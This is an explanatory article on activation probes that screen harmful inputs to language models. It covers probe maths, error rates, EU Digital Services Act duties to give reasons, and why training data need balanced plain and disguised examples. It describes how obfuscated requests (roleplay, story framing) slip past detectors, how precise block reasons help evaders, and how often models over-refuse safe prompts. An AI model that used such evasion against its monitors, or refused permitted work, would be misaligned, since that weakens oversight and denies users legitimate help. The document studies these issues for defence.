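# Training models to recognise harmful inputs from activations, and why they need examples of such inputs

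## How a moderation system reads a model's activations

Content moderation means finding and dealing with material that the law or a service's own rules forbid. The term comes from online platforms, where people and programs review users' posts. The European Union's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions*, applies the term to a provider's activities, "whether automated or not", aimed at detecting, identifying and addressing illegal content or information incompatible with the provider's terms and conditions.

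Moderation systems also screen conversations between people and language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and Gemini. They check what the person sends (the input) and what the model answers (the output). Developers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) judge current refusal training not robust enough, which is why companies add separate systems to monitor the traffic. An input counts as harmful if the moderation policy in force requires the system to block it or send it for review, so a question about network security may be harmful under one company's policy and not under another's.

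Most moderation systems work from the text. Some newer ones use the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, in the hope that they carry information about a request's purpose that the wording hides. It is still disputed whether these systems can give trustworthy reasons for their decisions, and whether they must be trained on examples of harmful requests, including disguised ones.

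### From a sentence to activations

The question "How do I kill a Python process?" is harmless, because it is about stopping a running program that uses the programming language Python. Before the question reaches a language model, software splits it into tokens, which are short pieces of text, often whole words. Suppose it produces eight tokens here, one for each of the seven words and one for the question mark.

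The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer revises the list for each token, drawing on the lists of earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or a "hidden state". The model that produces the activations is the host model, and it is usually the one the moderation system protects.

Even a short question produces a large amount of activation data. Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with about 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), has 62 layers, and each activation holds 5,376 numbers (Ji, 2025, *Gemma explained*). Eight tokens therefore give 8 × 62 = 496 activations, or about 2.7 million numbers. These are ordinarily "used, then discarded", according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's post about its own moderation system.

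In a model of this kind, the activation at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "How do I kill a Python process", the activation at "kill" can reflect "How do I" but not "a Python process". The activation at "process" can reflect the whole phrase, so it can differ from the one that would follow if "kill" had its violent sense. A detector that reads only one early token may therefore miss the word that shows which sense is meant.

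Developers choose which layers to read by testing them. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared candidate layers of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B on held-out data and chose layer 31 of 80. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the paper behind Anthropic's post, read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 together and found that detection got worse as they used fewer.

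### From an activation to a decision

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and gives a score. The simplest sort is linear. Write h for an activation. The probe consists of a second list of numbers, w, as long as h, and one further number, b. Its score is

p = sigmoid(w·h + b)

To compute w·h, we multiply each number in h by the number in the same place in w, then add up the products. Adding b shifts the total up or down. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)) for a total z, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimate of the probability that the input is harmful.

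As an invented example, suppose activations have only three numbers, with w = (0.5, 1, −2) and b = −1. If the Python question gives h = (2, −1, 0.5), then w·h = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Adding b gives −2, and the sigmoid of −2 is about 0.12. A harmful request with h = (3, 1, −0.5) would give 1.5 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2.5, and a score of about 0.92. We can picture w as a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the score. The builders find this direction by fitting w and b to examples, normally ones labelled harmful or benign.

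A message has many tokens, and the probe has to combine them into one score. Averaging the token scores works badly on long inputs. If ten tokens in a message of a thousand score 0.9 and the rest score 0.05, the average is about 0.06, barely higher than it would be without the dangerous passage. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues used a running average instead. Each new token's score counts for half and the previous average for the other half, and the probe reports the highest value this average reaches. If the ten tokens in the example are consecutive, that value is about 0.9. An attention probe learns from the training data which tokens to weight. McKenzie's team compared six ways of combining tokens and found that attention probes did best overall, though by a small margin, and that reading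 only the last token did consistently poorly.

To turn scores into decisions, the operator picks a threshold, and the system flags any input that scores above it. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would flag the harmful request but not the Python question. The operator also chooses what happens after a flag. The system may refuse the request, queue it for a human reviewer, or send it to a slower, more accurate classifier. Kramár and colleagues also test a system with two thresholds, in which inputs below the lower threshold pass, inputs above the higher one count as harmful, and only the uncertain ones in between go to a full language model to be classified.

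### Guard models, and what a probe saves

The established alternative is a guard model, a separate language model that reads the text itself and classifies it. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a typical one, which receives the user's message first and returns a verdict of safe or unsafe, with scores for categories of harm, before the message goes to the model that will answer. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard 2, which is built on an 8-billion-parameter model, screens answers as well as requests, and writes out its verdict and the categories the text violates. *AprielGuard* (2025) lists a larger one, Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters and takes images as well as text.

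A guard model can screen requests to any language model, including one whose internals the operator cannot access. A probe needs access to the host model's activations, and its builders fit it to that specific model. It may still work on closely related models, though. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes trained on a base model ranked requests about as well on two later models derived from it, in each of four model families.

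The probe's great advantage is that it adds little computation. A guard model must process every token from scratch, whereas a probe reuses activations that the host model computes anyway to answer the message. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the difference. A linear probe on every layer performs one multiplication and one addition for each number in each layer's activation, or 2 × L × d operations per token for L layers and activations of length d. For Gemma 3 27B, they take L = 46 and d = 4,096, which gives about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, needs roughly two operations per parameter, or about 8 billion per token.

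The paper's dimensions for the 27B model do not match Google's. With the 62 layers and 5,376 numbers per layer that Ji gives, the probe needs about 667,000 operations. The paper's figure for the 4B model is consistent with *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), which lists close to 3.9 billion parameters, excluding the part that handles images. The 4B model therefore needs about 12,000 times as many operations as the probe, rather than about 21,000 times, and the conclusion still holds.

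Some probes need more computation. The earlier Anthropic study included a version that appends a question about harmfulness to the user's message and reads the activation at the end. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that processing this extra text adds about 3% to the host model's computation, compared with 0.1% for the plain version. They call these figures illustrative because the true ones are confidential. Both are well below their estimate of about 25% for using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) used a probe with 12.6 million parameters, much larger than a linear probe, on a host model with 8 billion. The probe still ran in under a millisecond, while generating an answer typically took 50 to 500 milliseconds.

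Probes and text classifiers seem to make different mistakes. *Activation Monitoring*, a research abstract from 2024, reports that their errors were uncorrelated, which is a reason to run both.

### Three kinds of output

If a system produces only a score from a model's activations, a moderator who sees 0.12 beside the Python question learns how the probe rated the question but not why.

Another possible output is a set of named patterns. Some researchers build classifiers on sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express an activation as a handful of active patterns from a very large set. People or other language models name each pattern by reading the texts in which it is active, so the names are interpretations and can be wrong. For the Python question, the output might be "software administration: strong; ending or stopping something: moderate; violence: weak".

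The third kind is a description in words. An activation verbaliser is a language model trained to take activations as input and describe them, or answer questions about them, in ordinary sentences. It might produce "a programmer wants to stop a program that is still running". Such a sentence is far easier to use than a score, but also easier to believe without good reason. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly states what produced the decision or what the activation encodes. A guard model's category label is also in words, but the guard model derives it from the text, so the label carries no information about the host model's activations.

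### Counting the errors

Suppose a probe scores four harmful inputs at 0.92, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five benign inputs at 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.12 and 0.05. The false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that the system flags, and it depends on the threshold.

| Threshold | Harmful inputs flagged | Benign inputs flagged (false positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
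| 0.50 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Researchers often want a measure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false positive rate over all thresholds. *Classification*, a page from Google's machine-learning course, describes AUROC more intuitively as the probability that a randomly chosen positive example (here, a harmful input) ranks above a randomly chosen negative one. For example, four harmful and five benign inputs make 20 pairs. If the harmful input scores higher in 17 of them, the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1.

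A detector can have a high AUROC and still be too inaccurate to use alone. The attention probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development datasets. On the test datasets, with the threshold set for a false positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught only 43% of "high-stakes" conversations, a broader class than harmful inputs, and the best language-model classifier caught 55%. If 100 of a million messages were harmful, a detector with the probe's rates would flag 43 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones. That may be tolerable when a flag only triggers a second check, but not when the system refuses every flagged message.

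For this reason, developers often fix the false positive rate first, then set the threshold to match. Most comparisons in *Constitutional Classifiers++* use the threshold at which a classifier flags 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. A threshold chosen this way works only for traffic similar to the data used to set it. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another, and recommends that anyone deploying a probe recalibrate it on their own data.

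### Disguised requests and innocent look-alikes

One of the two kinds of input that cause most of the difficulty is the obfuscated harmful input, whose wording, encoding or framing hides its purpose from a reader of the surface text. Suppose a household's policy forbids telling a child where the birthday presents are. A child who asks "Where are my presents?" plainly violates it. A child who asks for a bedtime story about a mouse that lives in the house and discovers some wrapping paper, with particular attention to the mouse's route, is asking for the same information in disguise. *HaloGuard 1.0* aims to cover general forms of obfuscation, including roleplay, narrative framing, claims of authority and encodings.

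A matched benign example is a harmless input that shares the form or vocabulary of a harmful one. A request for a bedtime story about a mouse who learns to bake matches the disguised request in form. The Python question matches a violent one in vocabulary. It is slightly adapted from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test for chat models that contains 250 safe prompts resembling unsafe ones and 200 unsafe counterparts. The unsafe prompts change the safe ones as little as possible, so "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Llama 2, with its original instructions from Meta, refused 38% of the safe prompts outright and another 21.6% in part. Röttger and colleagues attribute this to oversensitivity to certain words.

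Probes can also flag benign prompts that merely sound harmful. The probes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* flagged between 29% and 42% of such prompts in a set independent of their training data. The problem is acute in computer security. Kramár and colleagues point out that a request to attack a system looks very much like the common and valuable requests of people who defend one, so their training data include both attacks and "hard negatives", benign prompts that a detector could easily mistake for attacks.

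## Why moderators might want reasons drawn from activations

When a moderation system blocks a message, the person who wrote it, the employee who reviews the decision, and the auditor who checks the system as a whole may each want to know why. An explanation that suits one can be useless to another. Reasons drawn from activations are most useful to the reviewer and the auditor, while the writer usually needs something simpler.

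### Who needs a reason, and for what

Suppose the child looking for the birthday presents sends a chatbot the request for a mouse story, and the chatbot's moderation system blocks it.

The child needs to know which rule the request broke and how to contest the decision, and a list of patterns inside the host model would add nothing to that. It is enough to tell the child, "This story would reveal where the presents are, which the house rules forbid. If you think this is a mistake, ask your father."

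A reviewer has to decide whether the block was right, often quickly. Because a disguised request looks harmless, a reviewer who sees only the text and a score of 0.92 may think the flag is an error. Knowing that the system reacted to the passage about the mouse's route would help. But a plausible reason can also make a wrong flag look right, so the reviewer needs to be able to check the reason against the message.

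An auditor looks at many decisions together, and might check whether the system also blocks stories about mice that bake. The auditor needs accurate reasons, even if they are hard to read. If the log lists "reveals the location of presents" as the reason for every blocked story, but the probe is reacting to the word "mouse", the auditor would miss the fault and the developers would not know what to fix.

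### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act requires some companies to give reasons for moderation decisions. Its duties depend on the kind of service. The broadest category is "intermediary service", which includes hosting services. A hosting service stores information that users provide, at the users' request. An online platform, such as a social network, is a hosting service that also makes this information available to the public.

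Article 17, in the text published by the Council of the EU, applies to all hosting services. A provider must give users a "clear and specific statement of reasons" if it removes, hides or demotes their content, or suspends their account or their access to the service, because the content is illegal or breaks the provider's terms. In the statement, the provider must give the facts it relied on, disclose any use of automated means in the decision, cite the law or contractual term at issue, explain why the content breaches it, and describe how the user can appeal. The information must be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". The duty does not apply if the provider has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive bulk advertising.

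A bare probe score would not meet these requirements, because it does not identify a rule or give an explanation. However, Article 17 does not require the provider to explain how a classifier produced its score. A provider that disclosed its use of automation and explained the breach in plain language could apparently comply without mentioning activations.

Article 20 adds a right to complain, but only against online platforms. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and qualified staff must supervise the decision, which cannot be made by automated means alone. Article 21 also lets users take the dispute to a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding. Both articles exempt small companies, unless their platform counts as very large.

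Articles 14 and 15 apply to all intermediary services and matter more to auditors. Providers must describe their moderation tools, including any algorithmic decision-making, in their terms and conditions. All but small companies must also report each year on their automated tools, with indicators of accuracy and the possible error rate.

### How far these duties reach chatbots

For auditors, EU law is fairly clear in the case of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties that follow, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* describes ChatGPT as the first AI chatbot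 with this status and reports that OpenAI will need a yearly outside audit and must give vetted researchers access to data.

A blocked user's position is much less clear, because the duties to give reasons and handle complaints apply to hosting services and online platforms. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine, in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function does not necessarily search the web, and that it is unclear whether the Commission will ever designate that function separately. They think OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function's risks because it is a system related to search.

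Legal scholars disagree about whether a chatbot is a hosting service. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is one because it stores users' prompts and users implicitly ask it to, since they could not otherwise continue a conversation or return to it later. Hacker and colleagues, whom they cite, argue that it is not, because users ask a model for information rather than provide it, and the model produces the text. Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for the model's answers but not for the prompts. If they are right, Article 17 could cover a block on a user's message, but it would be hard to apply to a block on the model's reply, since the user did not supply that text.

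Lorente and Gardhouse do not think private conversations make ChatGPT an online platform, because those conversations are not available to the public. They do think custom GPTs make it one. These are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can configure and publish for others to find. It would follow that the creator of a public custom GPT could use the Article 20 complaint procedure if OpenAI removed it, while a person whose private question OpenAI blocked could not.

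It is also unclear whether Article 17 covers single refusals. Closing an account is plainly on its list of restrictions, but declining to answer one message is not, unless we count it as suspending the service "in part". OpenAI's reports do not resolve this. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT and custom GPTs, and mentions that users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" under Article 20, without specifying which. OpenAI's report for 2024 covered terminated ChatGPT accounts and "feature-specific moderation".

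### Do explanations help?

There is some evidence that explanations can help moderators. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations reduced professional social media moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations had no effect on speed, and the moderators often ignored them.

For a moderator who spends seven hours a day on decisions, a saving of 7.4% would be about half an hour. That is useful to a company with thousands of moderators, but faster decisions are not necessarily better ones. The result also comes from hate speech on social media, where the offending words are usually visible, so it may not carry over to disguised requests. Nor does it show whether reasons help the people whose content a moderator removes. The difference between the two kinds of explanation probably applies more widely. If moderators ignore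 generic reasons, attaching "harmful content detected" to every flag may not help at all.

Explanations may also help developers find out what is wrong with a detector. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, trained a classifier on 20,000 reader comments from Civil Comments, a public collection drawn from about 50 news websites. The classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, reads the text itself and labels each comment toxic or non-toxic. They then tested it on 4,000 other comments:

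| | Flagged as toxic | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 196 | 120 |
| Non-toxic comments | 118 | 3,566 |

The classifier was right about 94% of the time and had an AUROC of about 0.94. These figures make it look better than it was, because 3,684 of the 4,000 comments were non-toxic. A program that never flagged anything would have been right 92% of the time. The classifier missed 38% of the toxic comments, and 38% of the comments it flagged were non-toxic.

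To find out why, Dhara and Sheth used two methods that estimate how much each word contributed to a decision. Shapley Additive Explanations, or SHAP, is based on a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. Integrated Gradients measures how strongly the classifier's score responds to each word as the input changes gradually from a blank baseline to the actual text. SHAP tended to attribute decisions to a few striking words, while Integrated Gradients spread the attribution across more of the text. The harmless comments that the classifier flagged were often political or emotional. One was a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary and the "deplorable masses", where SHAP attributed the error to individual charged words. The toxic comments that the classifier missed tended to be indirect.

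A developer could act on this, for instance by adding harmless political sarcasm to the training data. But Dhara and Sheth present explanation as a diagnostic aid, not a way to raise accuracy, and they did not retrain the classifier to see whether it improved. They relied on selected cases and did not test whether moderators found the explanations useful or measure whether the explanations were faithful. The two methods also disagreed, so a moderator who saw only the SHAP output might blame one rude word for a decision that Integrated Gradients would attribute to the whole sentence.

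### The argument for activations

Nothing so far requires the reasons to come from activations. A guard model could block the mouse story and then write a sentence justifying the block, and that sentence might well be correct. But if the model writes the sentence after reaching its verdict, the sentence did not influence the verdict. A capable language model could probably defend the opposite decision just as fluently. The reader therefore cannot tell from the sentence alone whether the system reacted to the hidden presents or to the word "mouse".

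Activations are different because the host model uses them to produce its answer and a probe uses them to produce its score. For a linear probe, we can trace the score exactly, so we know precisely what the decision depended on. In the invented example from the previous section, the harmful request scored 0.92, and the third number in its activation, −0.5, added 1 to the total. If that number had been 1.5, it would have subtracted 3, and the score would have been about 0.18, below the threshold of 0.5.

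We do not know what the third number in an activation means, because it has no label, and a real activation has thousands of such numbers. Someone has to translate them into words, and the translation can be wrong. An activation verbaliser may describe the activation as "looking for hidden presents", but the probe never received that description, so the description did not cause the probe's verdict, just as the guard model's sentence did not cause the guard model's verdict. The description could be true of the activation and still leave out the feature that led to the probe's verdict. Experiments are needed to measure how often verbalisers describe activations correctly.

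The argument works best when the system decides using the same named items it reports. If a system blocks a request because it has detected "hidden presents" and "asks for a location", and would have let it through without either of them, then listing those two items states the cause. We can check this by removing an item and seeing whether the decision changes. The names still have to be right, but the explanation is not produced separately from the decision.

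Disguised requests are another reason to look inside the host model. Anthropic argues that a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its final output. This claim is about detection rather than explanation, but if a probe catches a request that a text classifier labels harmless, the classifier's explanation will be of little use to the reviewer.

### Objections and replies

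An activation shows, at best, what the host model represented, and representing something is not against any rule. A novelist, a police officer and a thief may all cause a model to represent burglary. Whether a request is harmful depends on the policy, which the activation does not contain. This objection is especially serious for reasons given to a blocked user, because Article 17 requires the provider to cite a legal or contractual ground and explain the breach.

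One reply is to write the policy as rules over named items. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) does this with readable conditions, so that each flag can be traced to the rule that triggered it. In the household example, the rule might be "block if the request involves hidden presents and asks for a location". A moderator could then tell the child which rule applied and the auditor which items satisfied it. This works only if the rule captures what the policy forbids. A parent who asks the chatbot to record where the presents are would satisfy the same condition, and someone has to notice this and add an exception.

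Another objection is that a guard model may serve the user better, because it can read the written policy, cite the relevant clause and explain in plain language how the message breaches it. This seems right for the blocked user if the guard model made the decision. If a probe made it, the guard model's explanation would be a guess at the probe's reasons, while Article 17 requires the facts "relied on in taking the decision". An operator could avoid this mismatch by using the probe only to select messages for the guard model, which would then decide whether to block them. The user would get the guard model's reasons, and the reviewer and auditor could also see why the probe selected the message.

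Finally, detailed reasons can help people avoid detection. If the child learns from the system that the mouse's route revealed the request, the next story will have a mouse that stays at home and describes its surroundings. Even a plain refusal provides some information, because a determined person can try many versions and see which ones pass, but a precise reason shortens the search.

The usual answer to this kind of problem is to give different people different amounts of detail. The user could learn which rule applied, which reveals little because Article 14 already requires providers to publish their restrictions. Reviewers and auditors, who are not trying to get past the system, could see the passage and the internal patterns behind the flag. Article 17 seems to allow this, since it requires only as much precision as is reasonably possible in the circumstances. But the statement must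 still let the user appeal effectively. If the system blocks an innocent story, the user may find it hard to argue against "this request breaks the rule on presents" without knowing which part of the story caused the block.

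## Why a detector needs labelled examples: the argument and a worked case

The moderation policy has to come from outside the host model's activations, because they do not contain it. If one household forbids telling a child where the birthday presents are and another does not, the question "Where are my presents?" produces the same activations in both, but only the first household wants it blocked.

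The information about which inputs count as harmful usually comes from labels. Someone who knows the policy marks inputs as harmful or benign, and the builders fit the probe to those labels. Some methods need few or no harmful examples, and written rules can express part of the policy. But Rozenfeld and colleagues, whose rules combine named items such as "making a threat", still describe collecting hundreds of example sentences for such an item.

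### Many directions fit the same labels

Labels show which group each training input belongs to, but not which property puts it there. If every harmful example happens to be long and every benign one short, a probe that detects length will fit the labels as well as one that detects harm.

The problem is worse for activations because they contain so many numbers. In a space of d dimensions, a linear boundary can divide d + 1 points into two groups in any way, unless the points lie in a special pattern. An activation in Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 numbers, so a linear probe could almost always fit the labels of 5,000 training examples perfectly, even if the labels were random. If one direction fits, many others do too.

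Directions that fit the same labels can be nearly perpendicular. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), a study of how models represent the priority of different instructions, used three standard methods to find a direction in Llama-3.1-8B, and all three separated the two classes cleanly. The study compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 or −1 for directions along the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ignoring sign, the averages for the three pairs of methods were 0.02, 0.07 and 0.30.

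### The difference-of-means rule

The simplest of these methods needs no search. We average the activations of the harmful examples, average those of the benign examples, and subtract:

w = mean(harmful) − mean(benign)

The threshold is the score of the point halfway between the two averages. Marks and Tegmark (2023) call this kind of detector a mass-mean probe in *The Geometry of Truth* and use it to separate true statements from false ones.

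Under this rule, a property contributes to w in proportion to the difference between its averages in the two groups of examples, whether or not it has anything to do with harm. A property with the same average in both groups cancels out.

### A worked case

Suppose an activation has only three numbers and, unlike in a real activation, each is labelled with what it means. The first, harm, is higher the more clearly the model represents a forbidden purpose. The second, form, is 1 for a question, −1 for a command and 0 for anything else. The third, obfuscation, is 1 for a disguised request and 0 for a plain one.

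We begin with harmful questions, such as "Where are my presents?", at (1, 1, 0), and benign commands, such as "Tell me a joke", at (0, −1, 0). Then

w = (1, 1, 0) − (0, −1, 0) = (1, 2, 0)

The halfway point is (0.5, 0, 0), so the threshold is 0.5. The harmful questions score 3 and the benign commands score −2. The probe always classifies inputs like the training examples correctly.

Now the child types "Tell me where my presents are", a harmful command at (1, −1, 0). It scores 1 − 2 = −1, so the probe misses it. The benign question "Where are my shoes?", at (0, 1, 0), scores 2, so the probe flags it. The probe responds more to whether an input is a question than to whether it is harmful.

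The rule failed because the two groups differed by 2 in form but only by 1 in harm. If questions and commands had been less than 1 apart on the form coordinate, the same rule would have classified all four inputs correctly. An imbalance in the examples therefore does not always cause errors. The risk is greatest when the host model represents the irrelevant property more strongly than the relevant one.

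*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained probes for 55 categories of harm, using ten harmful questions for each category and ten prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, as the safe baseline. The probes were highly accurate on held-out examples, but those examples came from the same sources as the training data, so the probes may have detected some difference between the two collections other than harm. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues found that probes with near-perfect scores on such tests often failed on other datasets.

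We can fix the invented probe by changing its training examples. The table shows each input's score and any error after each change.

| Training examples | w | Threshold | Harmful command | Benign question | Obfuscated harmful | Obfuscated benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions, benign commands | (1, 2, 0) | 0.5 | −1, missed | 2, wrongly flagged | 0.4, missed | 0 |
| Both forms in both groups | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.4, missed | 0 |
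| Obfuscated harmful inputs added | (0.7, 0, 0.5) | 0.37 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.5, wrongly flagged |
| Obfuscated benign inputs added too | (0.7, 0, 0) | 0.245 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |

In the second row, each group is half questions and half commands. Form therefore averages 0 in both groups and cancels, leaving only harm. The probe now classifies every plain request correctly.

The child then asks for the bedtime story about a mouse and its route past the wrapping paper. To keep the sums simple, we treat a story request as neither a question nor a command. The host model detects some of the purpose, but less than it would in a plain request, so the activation is (0.4, 0, 1). The score of 0.4 is below the threshold, so the detector does not block the story.

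Adding such stories to the harmful examples lets the probe catch them, but it also makes the probe flag harmless stories. If we add as many as there are plain harmful requests, the harmful average becomes (0.7, 0, 0.5), while the benign average stays at (0, 0, 0). The harmful story now scores 0.78, enough to be caught, but most of that score comes from obfuscation, which contributes 0.5, while harm contributes 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. A request for a story about a mouse who learns to bake, at (0, 0, 1), also gets the 0.5 for obfuscation, which is enough for the probe to flag it.

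When we add an equal number of baking mice to the benign examples, obfuscation averages 0.5 in both groups, so it cancels out. All the inputs now fall on the correct side of the threshold, although the obfuscated harmful story clears it by only 0.035.

### What logistic regression does differently

Builders often use logistic regression instead. It starts from some w and b and adjusts them to reduce a penalty, log(1 + e^(−u)), averaged over the training examples, where u is w·h + b for a harmful example and −(w·h + b) for a benign one. The penalty is close to zero for an example well on the correct side of the boundary, and grows as the example approaches or crosses the boundary.

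The hardest examples influence logistic regression most, whereas the difference of means counts every example in a group equally. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that logistic regression can separate two groups better when the line between their averages is not the best direction for telling them apart.

If a linear boundary can separate the examples perfectly and training barely penalises large weights, logistic regression approaches the "max-margin" solution, which is the boundary farthest from the nearest examples. With the last training set in the table, it would put the cut-off at a harm value of 0.2, halfway between the benign inputs at 0 and the obfuscated harmful ones at 0.4. The difference of means puts it at 0.245 ÷ 0.7 = 0.35, because the easy harmful examples pull the average up. Logistic regression would therefore catch obfuscated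 requests with harm values between 0.2 and 0.35, which the difference of means would miss.

It would not have prevented the earlier mistakes, though. With the first training set, it finds the same direction as the difference of means, (1, 2, 0). With the third, it also flags the baking mouse.

In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) assume that a concept's features are cleanly separate from all others and can classify every training example correctly on their own. They prove that a max-margin probe will still put weight on the other features if those also separate the examples nearest the boundary, because using both widens the gap between the classes. This holds even if the other features don't correlate with the concept in the rest of the data. For example, a builder who balanced questions and commands overall could still get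 a probe that relies on form if the borderline harmful examples were all questions and the borderline benign ones were all commands.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that a max-margin probe is also biased towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, because a small weight on such a direction is enough to push two groups far apart and max-margin training penalises large weights. They correct this by whitening the activations, which rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction and no two directions are correlated. The builder can do this without knowing which misleading property to look for.

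Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on photographs of birds in which the type of bird usually matched the background. It raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. On a language task where negation words were the misleading clue, it made no significant difference. They did not test it on harmful inputs. Whitening would not help with the first training set in the worked case, because harm and form always change together there, and no rescaling can separate them without some examples in which they differ.

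The choice of method also matters for explaining a detector's decisions, because a direction can sort inputs well and still be a poor account of what the model uses. Marks and Tegmark added their directions to the activations for false statements to test whether this changed what the model did. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labels false statements true as confidently as it labels real truths. In LLaMA-2-13B, with training statements about which country a city is in, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction only 0.13, although the two classified statements about equally well. These experiments were about truth, so the same gap may not appear for harm.

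### Four kinds of example

The worked case needed harmful and benign examples, each in plain and obfuscated form. If the only obfuscated examples are harmful, the detector learns to flag obfuscation.

Developers of safety data have reached the same conclusion. WildJailbreak, a public collection of prompts for training and testing models, contains all four kinds. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025) describes its plain benign prompts as resembling unsafe prompts in keywords or topics, and its obfuscated benign prompts as looking like attacks but carrying no harmful intent. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), which introduced the collection, says it includes the obfuscated benign prompts because training only on obfuscated harmful ones could make a model refuse too often.

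The proportions matter as well. In the worked case, the weight on obfuscation equals the share of harmful examples that are obfuscated minus the share of benign examples that are. It is zero only when the two shares match, and equal numbers of obfuscated examples do not guarantee that. Rao, Han and colleagues (2024), in *WildGuard*, give these counts for one part of their training data, the synthetic prompts that come without a model's answer:

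| | Plain | Obfuscated | Share obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,451 | 11,289 | 52% |
| Benign | 3,086 | 11,411 | 79% |

The two obfuscated groups are almost the same size. But in our three-number world, a difference-of-means probe trained on these prompts alone would give obfuscation a weight of 0.52 − 0.79 = −0.27, so obfuscation would count as evidence that a prompt is harmless. This is not a criticism of WildGuard, which is a guard model that reads text and has other training data that change the balance. Someone building a probe could avoid the problem by weighting the four groups equally.

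Rao and colleagues also retrained WildGuard without the synthetic obfuscated prompts. Its F1 score on obfuscated test prompts fell from 85.5 to 77.1. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct. The drop shows that training on obfuscated examples helped, but not whether the harmful or benign ones were responsible, because the researchers removed both together.

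The four kinds are a minimum, because any other property that differs between the groups, such as topic, length or language, can enter w just as form did. Rozenfeld and colleagues warn that a detector trained on a hate-speech dataset to stop racist content will also flag harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. Four balanced groups would not prevent this if only the harmful examples mentioned ethnicity.

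Matched pairs control for many such properties at once. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that taking the difference between paired examples cancels whatever they share. "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a Python process?" have the same form and verb, and nearly the same length. The remaining difference includes the harm, but also the change in topic from people to software, so the builder needs many pairs that differ in other ways.

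Marks and Tegmark similarly found that probes for truth worked better on new kinds of statement when the training data included both statements and their opposites, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". They suggest that including both weakens the influence of features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other.

### Three uses of labels

Builders use labelled examples to find the direction, to set the threshold and to test the result. These uses call for different examples.

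In the worked case, the direction was right once we had balanced the forms. The last row's (0.7, 0, 0) points the same way as the second row's (1, 0, 0), and adding the obfuscated examples only lowered the threshold on the harm coordinate from 0.5 to 0.35. Someone could have lowered it by hand with the same result, but without obfuscated harmful examples they would not have known that it needed lowering, or by how much. In a real host model, harm in obfuscated requests may also lie partly along another direction, and the examples would then be needed to find that direction too.

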